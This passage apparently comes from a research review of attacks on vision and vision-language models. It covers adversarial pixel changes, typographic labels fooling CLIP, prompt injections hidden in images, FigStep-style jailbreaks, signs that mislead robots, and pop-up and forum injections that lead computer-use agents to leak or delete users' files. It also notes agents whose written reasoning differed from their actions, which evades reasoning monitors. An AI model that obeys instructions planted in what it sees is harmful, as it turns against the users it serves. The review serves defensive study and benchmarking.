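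One of the seven defenses compressed the image or rebuilt it from patches of clean pictures. These steps have no usable gradient, but their output looks much like their input, so Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as if the steps did nothing. Accuracy under attack fell from over 60% to zero. Another defense resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack covering all the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, which cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. In all, they defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partly. Developers who blur or recompress an agent's screenshots rely on much the same idea.

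Athalye and colleagues acted as adaptive attackers, who know how a defense works and change the attack in response. They urged anyone proposing a defense to test it this way, and many researchers did. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around thirteen more published defenses whose own designers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that such testing can't be automated. The defender also has the harder task of ruling out every attack, since one that works is enough to break the defense.

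Adversarial training held up much better. The version that Athalye and colleagues tested, developed by Aleksander Madry and others, chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ; y; θ) ]

Here ℓ is the network's error on an image x with the true label y, and δ is any change within the allowed limit. The inner part finds the worst change for each image, and the outer part adjusts the network to reduce the error it causes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, the network was still 47% accurate when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Ordinary networks are about 95% accurate on the unaltered photographs and almost 0% accurate under this attack.

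Adversarial training protected networks, but only on about half the pictures. It was also hard to apply to large photographs and gave limited protection against other kinds of change. One of the broken defenses combined it with a new way of encoding pixels and had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had been trained against a weak attack.

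### How CLIP matches pictures with words

The networks in these experiments chose from a fixed list of labels. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, can use any label that someone can put into words. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, describe how it works. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and another turns a caption into a list of the same length, v. CLIP measures how well they match by the angle between them:

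similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

OpenAI trained the two networks together on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. Training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered its similarity to the other texts in the same batch. A developer can sort pictures of fruit by writing a caption for each kind, such as "a photo of an apple", and choosing the caption with the highest similarity score for each picture. Many vision-language models use CLIP's image network, or one trained in a similar way, as their encoder.

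CLIP learned to read, though nobody intended it to, because reading helps it match images with text. A photograph of a bakery, for example, often shows the bakery's name, and the caption often repeats it. How much a model learns to read seems to depend on how often its training pictures contain words. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff et al., 2025) found that a version of CLIP for X-rays registered written words more strongly than one for skin lesions, perhaps because X-rays often carry printed markers such as "R" for right.

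Because images and words share one space, an attacker can also alter an image so that a model matches it to a chosen phrase. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, until public CLIP models placed them close to the phrase "fake news". They then asked six commercial and open models, whose internals they hadn't used, whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the pictures fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5%, Grok 4.2 97.5% and a Gemini 3 model every time. The changes were no larger than those in the CIFAR-10 test, and the method was about a decade old.

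The same method could affect which television someone buys. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an altered product photograph led an assistant to recommend a particular luxury watch. Training a model to refuse bad instructions doesn't prevent this, because the photograph contains no instruction and the model answers honestly about what it perceives.

Zhang and colleagues found, however, that pictures with prominent text were harder to alter in a way that fooled the models, presumably because the models read so well. To make models say that the man arrested in a news story was Elon Musk, they altered the whole screenshot, because a model might otherwise have read the article and answered correctly.

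### The apple labeled "iPod"

CLIP can read text in images, so an attacker can fool it with only pen and paper. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) called this a typographic attack. When the researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. In another example, the word "iPod" appeared eight times across a picture of a meerkat, and CLIP gave "iPod" a score of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

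OpenAI researchers studied units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in any form, whether a photograph, a drawing or the written name. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, describes this degree of abstraction as "a new vector of attack". The Decoder reported that one unit responded to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, so CLIP classified a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank.

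A fair objection is that the test forced a choice between "apple" and "iPod" when the picture contained both. The error became much rarer with better-worded captions, which suggests that CLIP registers both the apple and the piece of paper. But a system used only to identify objects will seldom include a caption option that mentions a label stuck to one.

Goh and colleagues worked with a single version of CLIP. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, built from photographs of everyday objects with misleading handwritten words beside them. Nine people took the pictures, each with a different phone, handwriting and surroundings. Each scene also has a version with no added word and one with a word added digitally, which helps separate the effect of the word from the difficulty of the photograph. Across 99 vision-language models, the misleading words lowered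 accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Digital words had much the same effect as handwritten ones, so synthetic tests are a reasonable substitute for real photographs.

Some newer models do much better on these pictures. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99% of the questions about the attacked photographs correctly, while the smaller InternVL3.5-8B managed 79%. Both did much worse on a different test, in which a vision-language model had made up the misleading text to suit each picture. GPT-4.1-mini got 54.8% right and InternVL3.5-8B only 4.5%.

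A wrong label can also stay in a robot's memory. Iranmanesh and Liu placed stickers with the names of household objects around simulated homes where a robot had to fetch things. The stickers misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 episodes. It stored the wrong label in its map of the room, kept using it after the sticker was out of view, and sometimes picked up and delivered the wrong object. The researchers had modified the robot to rely on CLIP because its original detector wasn't vulnerable to written words, so the figure is weak evidence about household robots in general.

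### The parts of the network that carry words

CLIP's image network processes a picture in a series of layers. In each layer, units called attention heads weight the information from each patch of the picture. A summary token collects the heads' output, and CLIP compares the token's final state with the captions.

To find where written words enter that summary, Hufe and colleagues pasted wrong labels onto photographs and trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the pasted word from the summary after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the first half of the network and then rose sharply. By the last layer, the classifiers could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

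To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers added words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to the image patches containing the words. A few heads stood out, all in the second half of the network. Blocking their attention to these patches weakened the attack and increasing it strengthened the attack, so these heads were helping to cause the error.

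Dyslexify, the defense built on this finding, stops the heads from writing to the summary. It goes through them in order of how much they attend to text, leaves each one off if that improves accuracy on mislabeled pictures, and stops before accuracy on ordinary pictures falls by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, it switched off 8 of 144 heads. In a version of CLIP that identifies melanoma, misleading words had cut accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

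Attention is a rough guide, because a head can attend to a patch without passing on what is written there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore also measured what each head passes on. They drew random directions in a head's output, each of which might stand for some feature, and calculated the influence of every patch j on that feature as

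influence = Aⱼ × (Vⱼ − F)

where Aⱼ is the head's attention to the patch, Vⱼ is how strongly the patch carries the feature, and F is the attention-weighted average over all patches. A head is suspect if the influence comes mainly from patches with text. The search took less than a minute per model and needed no labels for the objects in the pictures. On one large version of CLIP, switching off the suspect heads raised accuracy on a set of mislabeled photographs from 53.4% to 76.2%.

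These gains mostly disappear in the models that agents use. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to seven vision-language models, accuracy under attack rose by 0.01 to 1.73 percentage points. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this kind of difficulty. CLIP represents a picture by its summary token, but many vision-language models also pass the individual patches to the language model, and those patches carry information about the words in the picture.

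### Changing the words instead of the model

A simpler defense is to blur any text in an image before CLIP receives it. Hufe and colleagues tested this as a comparison, using a text detector to find the words. Blurring beat Dyslexify on mislabeled photographs for all five sizes of CLIP they tested, and it barely affected ordinary recognition. However, it has to run on every image, and it blurs useful words along with misleading ones.

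Lu and colleagues looked for a way to edit text more selectively. On 600 attacked pictures, two vision-language models averaged 57% accuracy, compared with 89% on the clean versions. Blurring the misleading words mildly, changing their font or lowering their contrast raised accuracy to 65%, while changing or removing their meaning raised it to 87%. A filter that makes text less striking is therefore unlikely to help much if the model can still read it.

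Their defense, QuISE, needs no access to the model's internals. It prompts the model to list the words in the picture that might affect its answer to the user's question. It then makes two copies of the picture and replaces those words with different terms unrelated to the question or the scene. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, QuISE uses that answer. If the answers differ, the original words may have been necessary to answer the question, so QuISE uses the model's answer for the original picture.

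| Defense | Gain in accuracy under attack | Cost on ordinary recognition | Cost to reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexify, on CLIP | 17 to 22 points on photographs with pasted labels | under 1 point on the matching clean photographs | 8 to 30 points on a word-recognition test |
| Concept localization, on CLIP | 8 to 36 points, depending on model and test | about half a point on average | no separate test |
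| QuISE, on vision-language models | 13 to 31 points overall | none | about 20% of performance on reading tasks, measured on one model |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the defenses. QuISE is the only one of the three with large gains on vision-language models. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong. But it has to query the model several times and edit the image twice, which would be slow for an agent that takes a new screenshot after every few clicks.

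None of the three papers reports a test against an adaptive attacker. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible for Dyslexify, because nobody can compute a gradient for a choice of words. This isn't very convincing, because an attacker can try many words and keep the ones that work. The researchers themselves warn that someone might design images to draw more attention from the heads they identified. Given the experience of 2018 and 2020, the figures in the table are best read as results against attackers who don't know about the defense.

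### Ignoring some words and reading others

Hufe and colleagues accept that their models lose reading ability, and recommend them only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading text. That tradeoff may suit a program that examines skin lesions, but not an agent that has to read prices and button labels.

QuISE comes closer to doing both because it uses a second copy of the picture. With one edited copy, the model kept 40% of its performance on questions that required reading. With two copies, and a requirement that the answers match, it kept 80%. Requiring three matching answers raised this to 83% but corrected slightly fewer attacks. The remaining loss presumably comes from cases where the model lacks the words it needs and makes the same wrong guess each time.

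Another of Lu and colleagues' experiments suggests why the last part is hard. They replaced misleading words with text that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question and either fit the picture or didn't. Irrelevant text did little harm, whether or not it fit the picture. Relevant text had much more influence, and accuracy was 10 to 12 points lower when it didn't fit the picture than when it did. Text that looks like an answer is therefore the most able to mislead a model, but a model has to read such text to answer many questions.

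A capable model can often resolve the conflict when the picture contains other evidence, as GPT-4.1-mini did with the handwritten labels. An apple with "iPod" written on it still looks like an apple. But an agent searching for the cheapest television can't tell a set's price from its appearance, so it must rely on the printed numbers alone.

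## From 2023: Instructions written in images

CLIP could only match pictures with captions, so a misleading word in a picture could at most cause a wrong match. By 2023 developers were joining image networks like CLIP's to language models trained to follow instructions. The combined model could describe a photograph, translate a menu in it or write a poem about it, depending on the request. Words in the photograph could therefore change which task the model performed, as well as the answer it gave.

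### From web pages to pictures

The idea of hijacking a model through the material it reads came from work on text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, most researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers hid instructions from visitors on test pages, and Bing Chat followed them. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's program. They didn't measure success rates, but they reported that their first drafts of the attacks often worked, even with spelling mistakes.

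They expected the same problem with images. They had no access to the version of GPT-4 that accepted images, so they tried smaller models and had some success with LLaVA, an open model that connects CLIP's image network to a chatbot. Their example was one of the first visual prompt injections.

Commercial chatbots had the same weakness when they began accepting pictures. In *Image to Prompt Injection with Google Bard* (2023), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reports giving Google's chatbot a picture that contained written instructions that July. When he asked Bard to describe the picture, it carried out the instructions.

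Three months later, *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) collected similar cases involving OpenAI's model. In the simplest, the user asked for a description of a picture, but the model followed instructions written in the picture and replied with a greeting. In a more serious case, also Rehberger's, text in a cartoon's speech bubbles led the model to summarize the user's private conversation and put the summary in the URL of another image. When the chat window tried to load that image, it sent the summary to Rehberger's server. Another case used text too faint for a person to notice.

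The leak depended on the chat window as well as the model, because the window loaded pictures from outside servers. Rehberger had reported this in April, and Willison was surprised that OpenAI still allowed it. The model's tendency to follow the text looked much harder to fix. Language models are useful because they follow instructions, and Willison knew of no workable way to make them follow only the good ones.

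### Steering a model with altered pixels

Readable text didn't work on every early model. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, tried it on LLaVA and another open model, PandaGPT, without success. They therefore altered the pixels to make the model produce a reply of their choice. This meant searching for the change δ that solves

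min over δ of L( M(q, x + δ), y* )

where x is the image, q is a question the user is likely to ask, M is the model's reply, y* is the reply the attacker wants, and L measures the mismatch between the two. It is the search for adversarial examples from ten years earlier, with a sentence in place of a label. The researchers adjusted the image to make each token of the sentence likely, given the ones before it.

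The chosen reply could itself contain an instruction, such as a promise to talk like a pirate. A chatbot's replies stay in the conversation history, so the promise influenced every later answer. The model could still answer questions about the picture correctly while doing what the attacker wanted. However, the user saw the promise in the first reply and could tell something was wrong. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) raises this objection and describes altered images that influence a model's answers without the model announcing it. In one example, MiniGPT-4, another early open model, refused a direct instruction to talk like a certain character but did so when given an altered image.

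Bagdasaryan and colleagues had full access to the models' internals, set no limit on the size of the changes and published only a few examples. An attacker targeting a commercial model usually has to develop the changes on other models and rely on them transferring. Dong and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered images this way and found that Bard then gave a wrong description 22% of the time and GPT-4V 45%. Instructions hidden in pixels probably transfer less well, because an instruction has to produce one particular result, while a description can be wrong in many ways. Readable text requires no access to the model's internals. It only requires a model that reads well, and later models read much better than LLaVA.

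### The same request, typed and shown

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and in 2023 they did this mostly with typed text. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models also refused the same requests when they appeared in a picture. This is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection because the user is the attacker. Gong and colleagues write that the picture and the typed message cooperate in a jailbreak but are in a "power struggle" in a prompt injection. The result still matters for agents because it shows whether rules learned from typed words also cover words in images.

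The researchers had GPT-4 write 500 harmful questions on ten topics restricted by AI companies' usage policies, and typed each one into six open models. They then reworded each question, put it in an image as plain black text on white, and sent the image with a harmless typed message. An attack counted as successful if people judged that any of five attempts had produced a prohibited answer. On average, the typed questions succeeded 44.8% of the time and the images 82.5%.

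The increase varied a lot between models. The version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, a language model with strict safety training, went from 23.8% to 82.6%. A version built on a language model with little safety training rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%. CogVLM's jump from 8.2% to 87% is misleading, because the model often failed to understand questions that came without a picture. Without CogVLM, the average still rises from 52.1% to 81.6%.

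Some of this difference came from the rewording. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the researchers typed everything in the FigStep version, including the words from the picture. This succeeded 60%, 30% and 0% of the time on three models, compared with 92%, 90% and 82% when those words were in the picture. But putting the question in a picture without rewording it succeeded only 0%, 26% and 4% of the time, which was worse on average than typing the same question.

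Gong and colleagues argue that the models had learned what words in an image mean without learning which of them to refuse. In two of the three models they examined, harmful and harmless questions produced clearly different internal activity when typed, but overlapping activity when shown as images.

OpenAI was already working on the problem. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) explains that methods for finding jailbreaks in typed text can't find them in a screenshot. The company therefore extracted the words from each image and ran them through its text moderation system. It also trained the model on harmful requests that mixed words and pictures. With OpenAI's measures in place, GPT-4V refused every request in a test set of screenshots. But Gong and colleagues report that a modified version of FigStep could jailbreak GPT-4V and its successor, GPT-4o.

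### Whether images are the weaker channel

It would be easy to conclude from FigStep that safety training always protects a model less well against images than against typed text. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, tested this at the technology company Cisco with 1,000 harmful prompts and four newer models. They sent each prompt both as typed text and as an image of the text, accompanied by a neutral message telling the model to follow the image. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained anything useful for the harmful purpose, even alongside warnings. The researchers define

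modality gap = success rate with images − success rate with typed text

so a negative gap means that the images worked less well. The image column below gives each model's highest rate across twelve font sizes.

| Model | Typed text | Image | Modality gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | −27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | −25.0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | −9.5 |
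| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | −0.7 |

Images are not always the easier channel to attack. None of the four models was more vulnerable to images than to text overall, and GPT-4o and Claude were much less vulnerable to images.

The choice of prompts may have favored typed text, because most were made with methods developed for text. Almost a quarter used GCG, which adds a string of characters optimized against language models. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% as images, perhaps because an image doesn't preserve the exact tokens. Losing the tokens can't be the whole explanation, since the same prompts worked about equally well both ways on Qwen. On Claude, the ordinary jailbreak prompts that made up most of the collection also succeeded more often as text (42.8%) than as images (21.0%).

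The researchers also turned off the guardrails that normally protect the three commercial models on Microsoft's cloud service. In a finished product, a filter that checks only typed text would lower the rate for typed instructions but not for those in images, which could reverse the gap. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) notes that common prompt injection filters check text but not the pixels of an accompanying image. Developers therefore have to test both channels in their own application.

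### Legibility and embedding distance

Font size mattered mostly because the models had to be able to read the text. Attack success rates rose steeply between 6 and 10 pixels and then leveled off. Severe damage to the image lowered success rates, as very small text did.

| Image | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-pixel text, unaltered | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Moderate blur | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
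| Rotated 30 degrees | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Heavy blur | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| 6-pixel text | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because Qwen's rate on unaltered 20-pixel text was 48.2% in the font-size experiment and 43.4% in this one. Rotation roughly halved the rates for Claude, Mistral and Qwen, as Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues point out in a summary on Cisco's blog. That effect is too large to be noise. Heavy blur stopped nearly all the attacks on Claude, but about a quarter of those on Mistral and Qwen still succeeded. An agent that received such blurred screenshots would also have trouble reading prices.

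Balakrishnan and colleagues looked for one measure that would track all these effects. They used embedding models, which, like CLIP, turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. If u is the list for the image and v is the list for the same words as text, the embedding distance is

d = ‖ u/‖u‖ − v/‖v‖ ‖

This distance is equivalent to CLIP's similarity score, since d² = 2 − 2 × similarity. In one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.265 to 1.090 as font size rose from 6 to 28 pixels, so similarity rose from about 0.20 to 0.41. Attacks succeeded more often as the distance shrank, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.93 across font sizes, depending on the embedding model and the target.

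These correlations compare different renderings of the same prompts on a single target model. The same 20-pixel images succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 73.8% on Mistral, so distance doesn't predict which model will comply. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, therefore explain the correlations by two factors, whether the model can read the text and whether it refuses. Distance seems to reflect mainly whether the model can read the text.

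Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest that defenders could use embedding distance to flag risky images with little computation. But defenders wouldn't know the attacker's text in advance, so they would have to compare each image with known attacks and might miss new wording. The study also included no harmless images, so it couldn't measure a false alarm rate.

### Signs aimed at robots

The prompts in the Cisco study requested harmful content, which gave the models a reason to refuse, but an instruction aimed at a robot can be ordinary. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used a small robotic vehicle that sent camera images to a vision-language model, which replied with driving commands. They placed a second vehicle directly in front of it, so the right command was to stop. They then added a printed sign with a short instruction to go ahead, on the second vehicle or beside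 it, and took pictures under varied lighting and from different positions.

| Model | Wrongly said to proceed, no sign | Sign on the other vehicle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, but took the sign to mean that it was safe to move forward. The sign changed how the model responded to an obstacle it had identified correctly, whereas a wrong label on an apple changes what a model identifies. GPT-4o was also the model that best resisted harmful requests in Cisco's images. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it from following harmless text in situations where doing so is dangerous.

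GPT-4o may have done worse than InternVL because it is better at reading text. Burbano and colleagues give this explanation for a related result, in which their signs kept working in new simulated scenes more reliably with GPT-4o.

Simply holding up a sign often failed. The researchers searched for wording and colors that worked across many images of a scene, and the wording generally mattered more than the colors. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded 6.3% of the time with optimized colors but poorly chosen words, 25.5% with optimized words in plain black and white, and 72.75% with the full method. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the robot's standing instructions and could test signs on the same model beforehand. The rates apply to a well-prepared attacker and to general-purpose models with no special training for driving.

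Text in a scene can also delay a robot's decisions, and on a road, braking too late could be as dangerous as making the wrong decision. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, found printed text that triggered long chains of reasoning and made models take up to 4.74 times as long to respond.

A vehicle can't avoid these attacks by ignoring all written instructions, because road workers use signs to direct traffic. It also can't check the identity of everyone it might meet on a public street. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the model has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and task. GPT-4o had the information to make that judgment, because the other vehicle was in plain view, but it still gave the command to proceed.

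## From 2024: Agents that act on what a screenshot shows

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer through screenshots, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. A chatbot that misread a picture usually just gave a bad reply, but an agent that made the same mistake could click something, download a file or disclose a private one. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) report in *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* that within days of Anthropic's release, people had hijacked the agent to run harmful commands and download suspicious files.

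Researchers soon began to measure how often this happens. Their results vary widely, partly because some count an attack as successful when the agent clicks in the wrong place, while others count it only when a file has left the computer.

### Clicks on pop-ups

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) added pop-ups to the screens of agents working on easy tasks, such as reopening a closed browser tab. They used 50 tasks from OSWorld, a simulated desktop, and 72 from VisualWebArena, a collection of copied websites. Some of the desktop agents received only screenshots. The other agents also received numbered tags on the clickable elements and a text outline of the screen.

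Each pop-up had a few words about the user's task, an instruction to click and a button. The main test assumed a very well-informed attacker, who knew the user's request, the pop-up's position and how the agent worked. A real attacker might buy an advertising slot or email a clickable image, and would usually know less. The researchers defined

attack success rate = clicks on pop-ups / all actions taken while a pop-up was on the screen

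The average across five models was 92.7% in OSWorld and 73.1% in VisualWebArena, and no model scored below 62% in either. The test software ignored clicks on the pop-ups, but the pop-ups still distracted agents from their tasks. No agent completed more than 10% of its desktop tasks under attack. Agents completed 43% to 49% of the website tasks, because many of those needed only a few correct actions.

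The researchers then changed one thing at a time, using GPT-4 Turbo on the desktop and GPT-4o on the websites.

| Version of the attack | Desktop, screenshots only | Desktop, with tags | Websites, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Half the size | 87.4% | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Labeled as an advertisement | 66.5% | 77.9% | 56.7% |
| User's task guessed from the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |
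| Position left out | 11.3% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| No text at all | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Agents almost never clicked on blank pop-ups, which means the words caused the clicks. The attacks succeeded far less often when the attacker had to guess the user's task, so the headline figures are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary advertiser could achieve.

The 11.3% is less reassuring than it looks because agents that had only a screenshot often couldn't locate the pop-up unless its text gave the coordinates. Their poor clicking accuracy protected them, and developers have worked hard to improve that accuracy.

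A low rate per action can also hide a high rate per task. When the researchers repeated a warning about pop-ups at every step, GPT-4 Turbo clicked on them in only 5.9% of its actions, but it did so at least once in 32% of its tasks. If an agent clicks with probability *p* at each of *n* independent steps, the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.059 and the maximum of 15 steps, this comes to 60%. The measured rate was lower, presumably because the clicks clustered in certain tasks and some tasks ended early. A single click can be enough to install malware, so the rate per task is usually the better measure of the danger.

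The agents wrote down their reasoning before each action, and in most successful attacks that reasoning mentioned something from the pop-up. But Zhang and colleagues also found cases in which the agent described the correct next step and then followed the pop-up's instruction on where to click. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

### From a click to a longer task

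An agent that clicks on a pop-up may not carry out a longer attack, such as finding a bank statement and sending it to a stranger. Cao and colleagues tested longer attacks with VPI-Bench, which has 306 cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker's request appeared in a pop-up on the first three sites and in a message on the other two. About 72% of the cases required access to the user's computer as well as the browser. More than half aimed both to leak information and to make an unauthorized change, such as deleting a file.

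The attacker in these tests didn't know what the user had asked for or how the agent worked. Three language models classified each run from its record by whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and whether it had completed it. The majority classifications matched human judgments 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions. Each cell in the table gives the attempted rate followed by the completed rate.

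| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 5.6% / 4.4% | 17.8% / 12.2% | 1.1% / 0% | 53.9% / 51.3% | 46.2% / 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 47.8% / 31.7% | 59.4% / 36.7% | 19.4% / 16.7% | 59.0% / 46.2% | 38.5% / 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98.3% | 100% / 96.5% | 23.3% / 16.7% | 41.7% / 36.7% |
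| GPT-5, browser use | 100% / 96.5% | 100% / 84.2% | 100% / 96.5% | 80.0% / 76.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse in a browser-use agent than in a computer-use agent on the three sites with pop-ups. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to protections in Anthropic's computer-use software that the open-source browser software lacked. Those protections probably explain part of it, but the two kinds of agent faced different sets of cases, and on Messenger the computer-use agent did worse.

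Agents were more likely to obey a malicious request that resembled the user's task. On the email site, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the malicious tasks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. Sending another email is a smaller departure from the task when the agent is already writing emails. Task similarity may also explain the low rates for computer-use agents on the BBC site, where the user wanted only a news summary.

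The rates of completed attacks leave out some harm. If an attacker wanted a file uploaded and then deleted, and the agent only uploaded it, the attack counted as attempted but not completed, even though the user's file had leaked.

### Attempted and completed harm

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to typing text where a site normally allows it, such as a forum comment, a chat message or a shared document, because few attackers can put a pop-up on someone else's website. The agents worked from screenshots of copied websites and could also operate a simulated Linux computer.

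The 864 cases pair each of nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software with help from a forum, with each of 24 harmful goals, in four variants per pair. The goals include stealing, deleting or altering files and shutting down services. The attacker couldn't see the user's request but had guessed its subject correctly, as someone posting on a page about installing a particular program might.

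In the main test, agents started on the page that contained the attack, so that failing to find the page wouldn't count as resisting the attack. Scripts checked whether the harm had occurred, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had tried to cause it. The researchers ran each case three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once, which gives higher rates than a single run would. The last column of the table shows completed attacks divided by attempted ones.

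| Agent | Attempted | Completed | Completed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 66.2% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 74.4% | 31.2% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 64.4% | 42.9% | 67% |
| Operator, user approves everything | 47.8% | 30.9% | 65% |
| Operator, user stops flagged attacks | 14.1% | 7.6% | 54% |

Operator's low rate depends heavily on the user. It paused to ask for confirmation of critical actions and to warn of suspected injections, and the researchers assumed the user would then stop the attack. When they assumed the user would approve everything, four times as many attacks ran to completion.

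The gap between attempts and completions depends mostly on how hard the harm is to carry out. Deleting a folder may take one command, but stealing a file means finding it, copying its contents, returning to the website and posting them. On the forum, GPT-4o attempted 95.2% of the file-tampering attacks and completed 90.5%. It attempted 88.3% of the thefts but completed none.

### Why a better agent can be more dangerous

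Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted fewer attacks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but completed more, because its greater skill at using a computer outweighed its greater caution.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns that an agent may seem to resist an attack only because following it is too much work. Some tests therefore report two rates. WASP, a test for web agents, measures how often the agent is diverted at any point and how often it completes the attacker's task (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025).

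The chance of harm is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(reaches the attack) × P(attempts it, once reached) × P(completes it, once attempted)

As agents get better at using computers, the first and third factors rise, and only caution lowers the second. Liao and colleagues provide enough data to estimate all three. They reran 50 of their most successful cases from the beginning of the user's task, so agents had to find the page themselves, and checked the outcomes by hand. The percentages below follow from their counts.

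| Agent | Reached the attack | Attempted it, once reached | Completed it, once attempted | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 91% | 78% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 78% | 77% | 80% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (46 cases) | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Opus 4.5 was about as willing to follow an attack as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it rarely got lost or made a mistake. With the skill of Opus 4.5 and its own level of caution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had an overall rate of 0.96 × 0.91 × 0.97, or about 85%. The rise from 50% to 83% was therefore due to greater competence.

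Opus 4.6 had the same overall completion rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for a different reason. It reached every attack, identified half as malicious and carried out the rest. Greater caution can evidently offset greater skill, but a completion rate alone doesn't show whether an agent's caution or its lack of skill is protecting users. These rates are also higher than a typical user would face, since the researchers chose cases that worked especially well on earlier agents.

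Developers have since replaced all the commercial models in these three studies, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Operator's original model, Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 Pro, and every Claude model up to Opus 4.6. Current models have had more training against injected commands, so the percentages don't describe them, but the arithmetic still applies to any agent.

### Commands in altered pixels

All these attacks used words that a person could read. Aichberger and colleagues instead altered pixels in one part of the screen, without adding any visible instruction, so that an agent would write a harmful command. They placed the altered patch in a desktop background or a social media post, where it filled about a seventh of the screenshot. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, in a simulated Windows environment. One command used up the computer's memory, and another opened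 a website the attacker chose.

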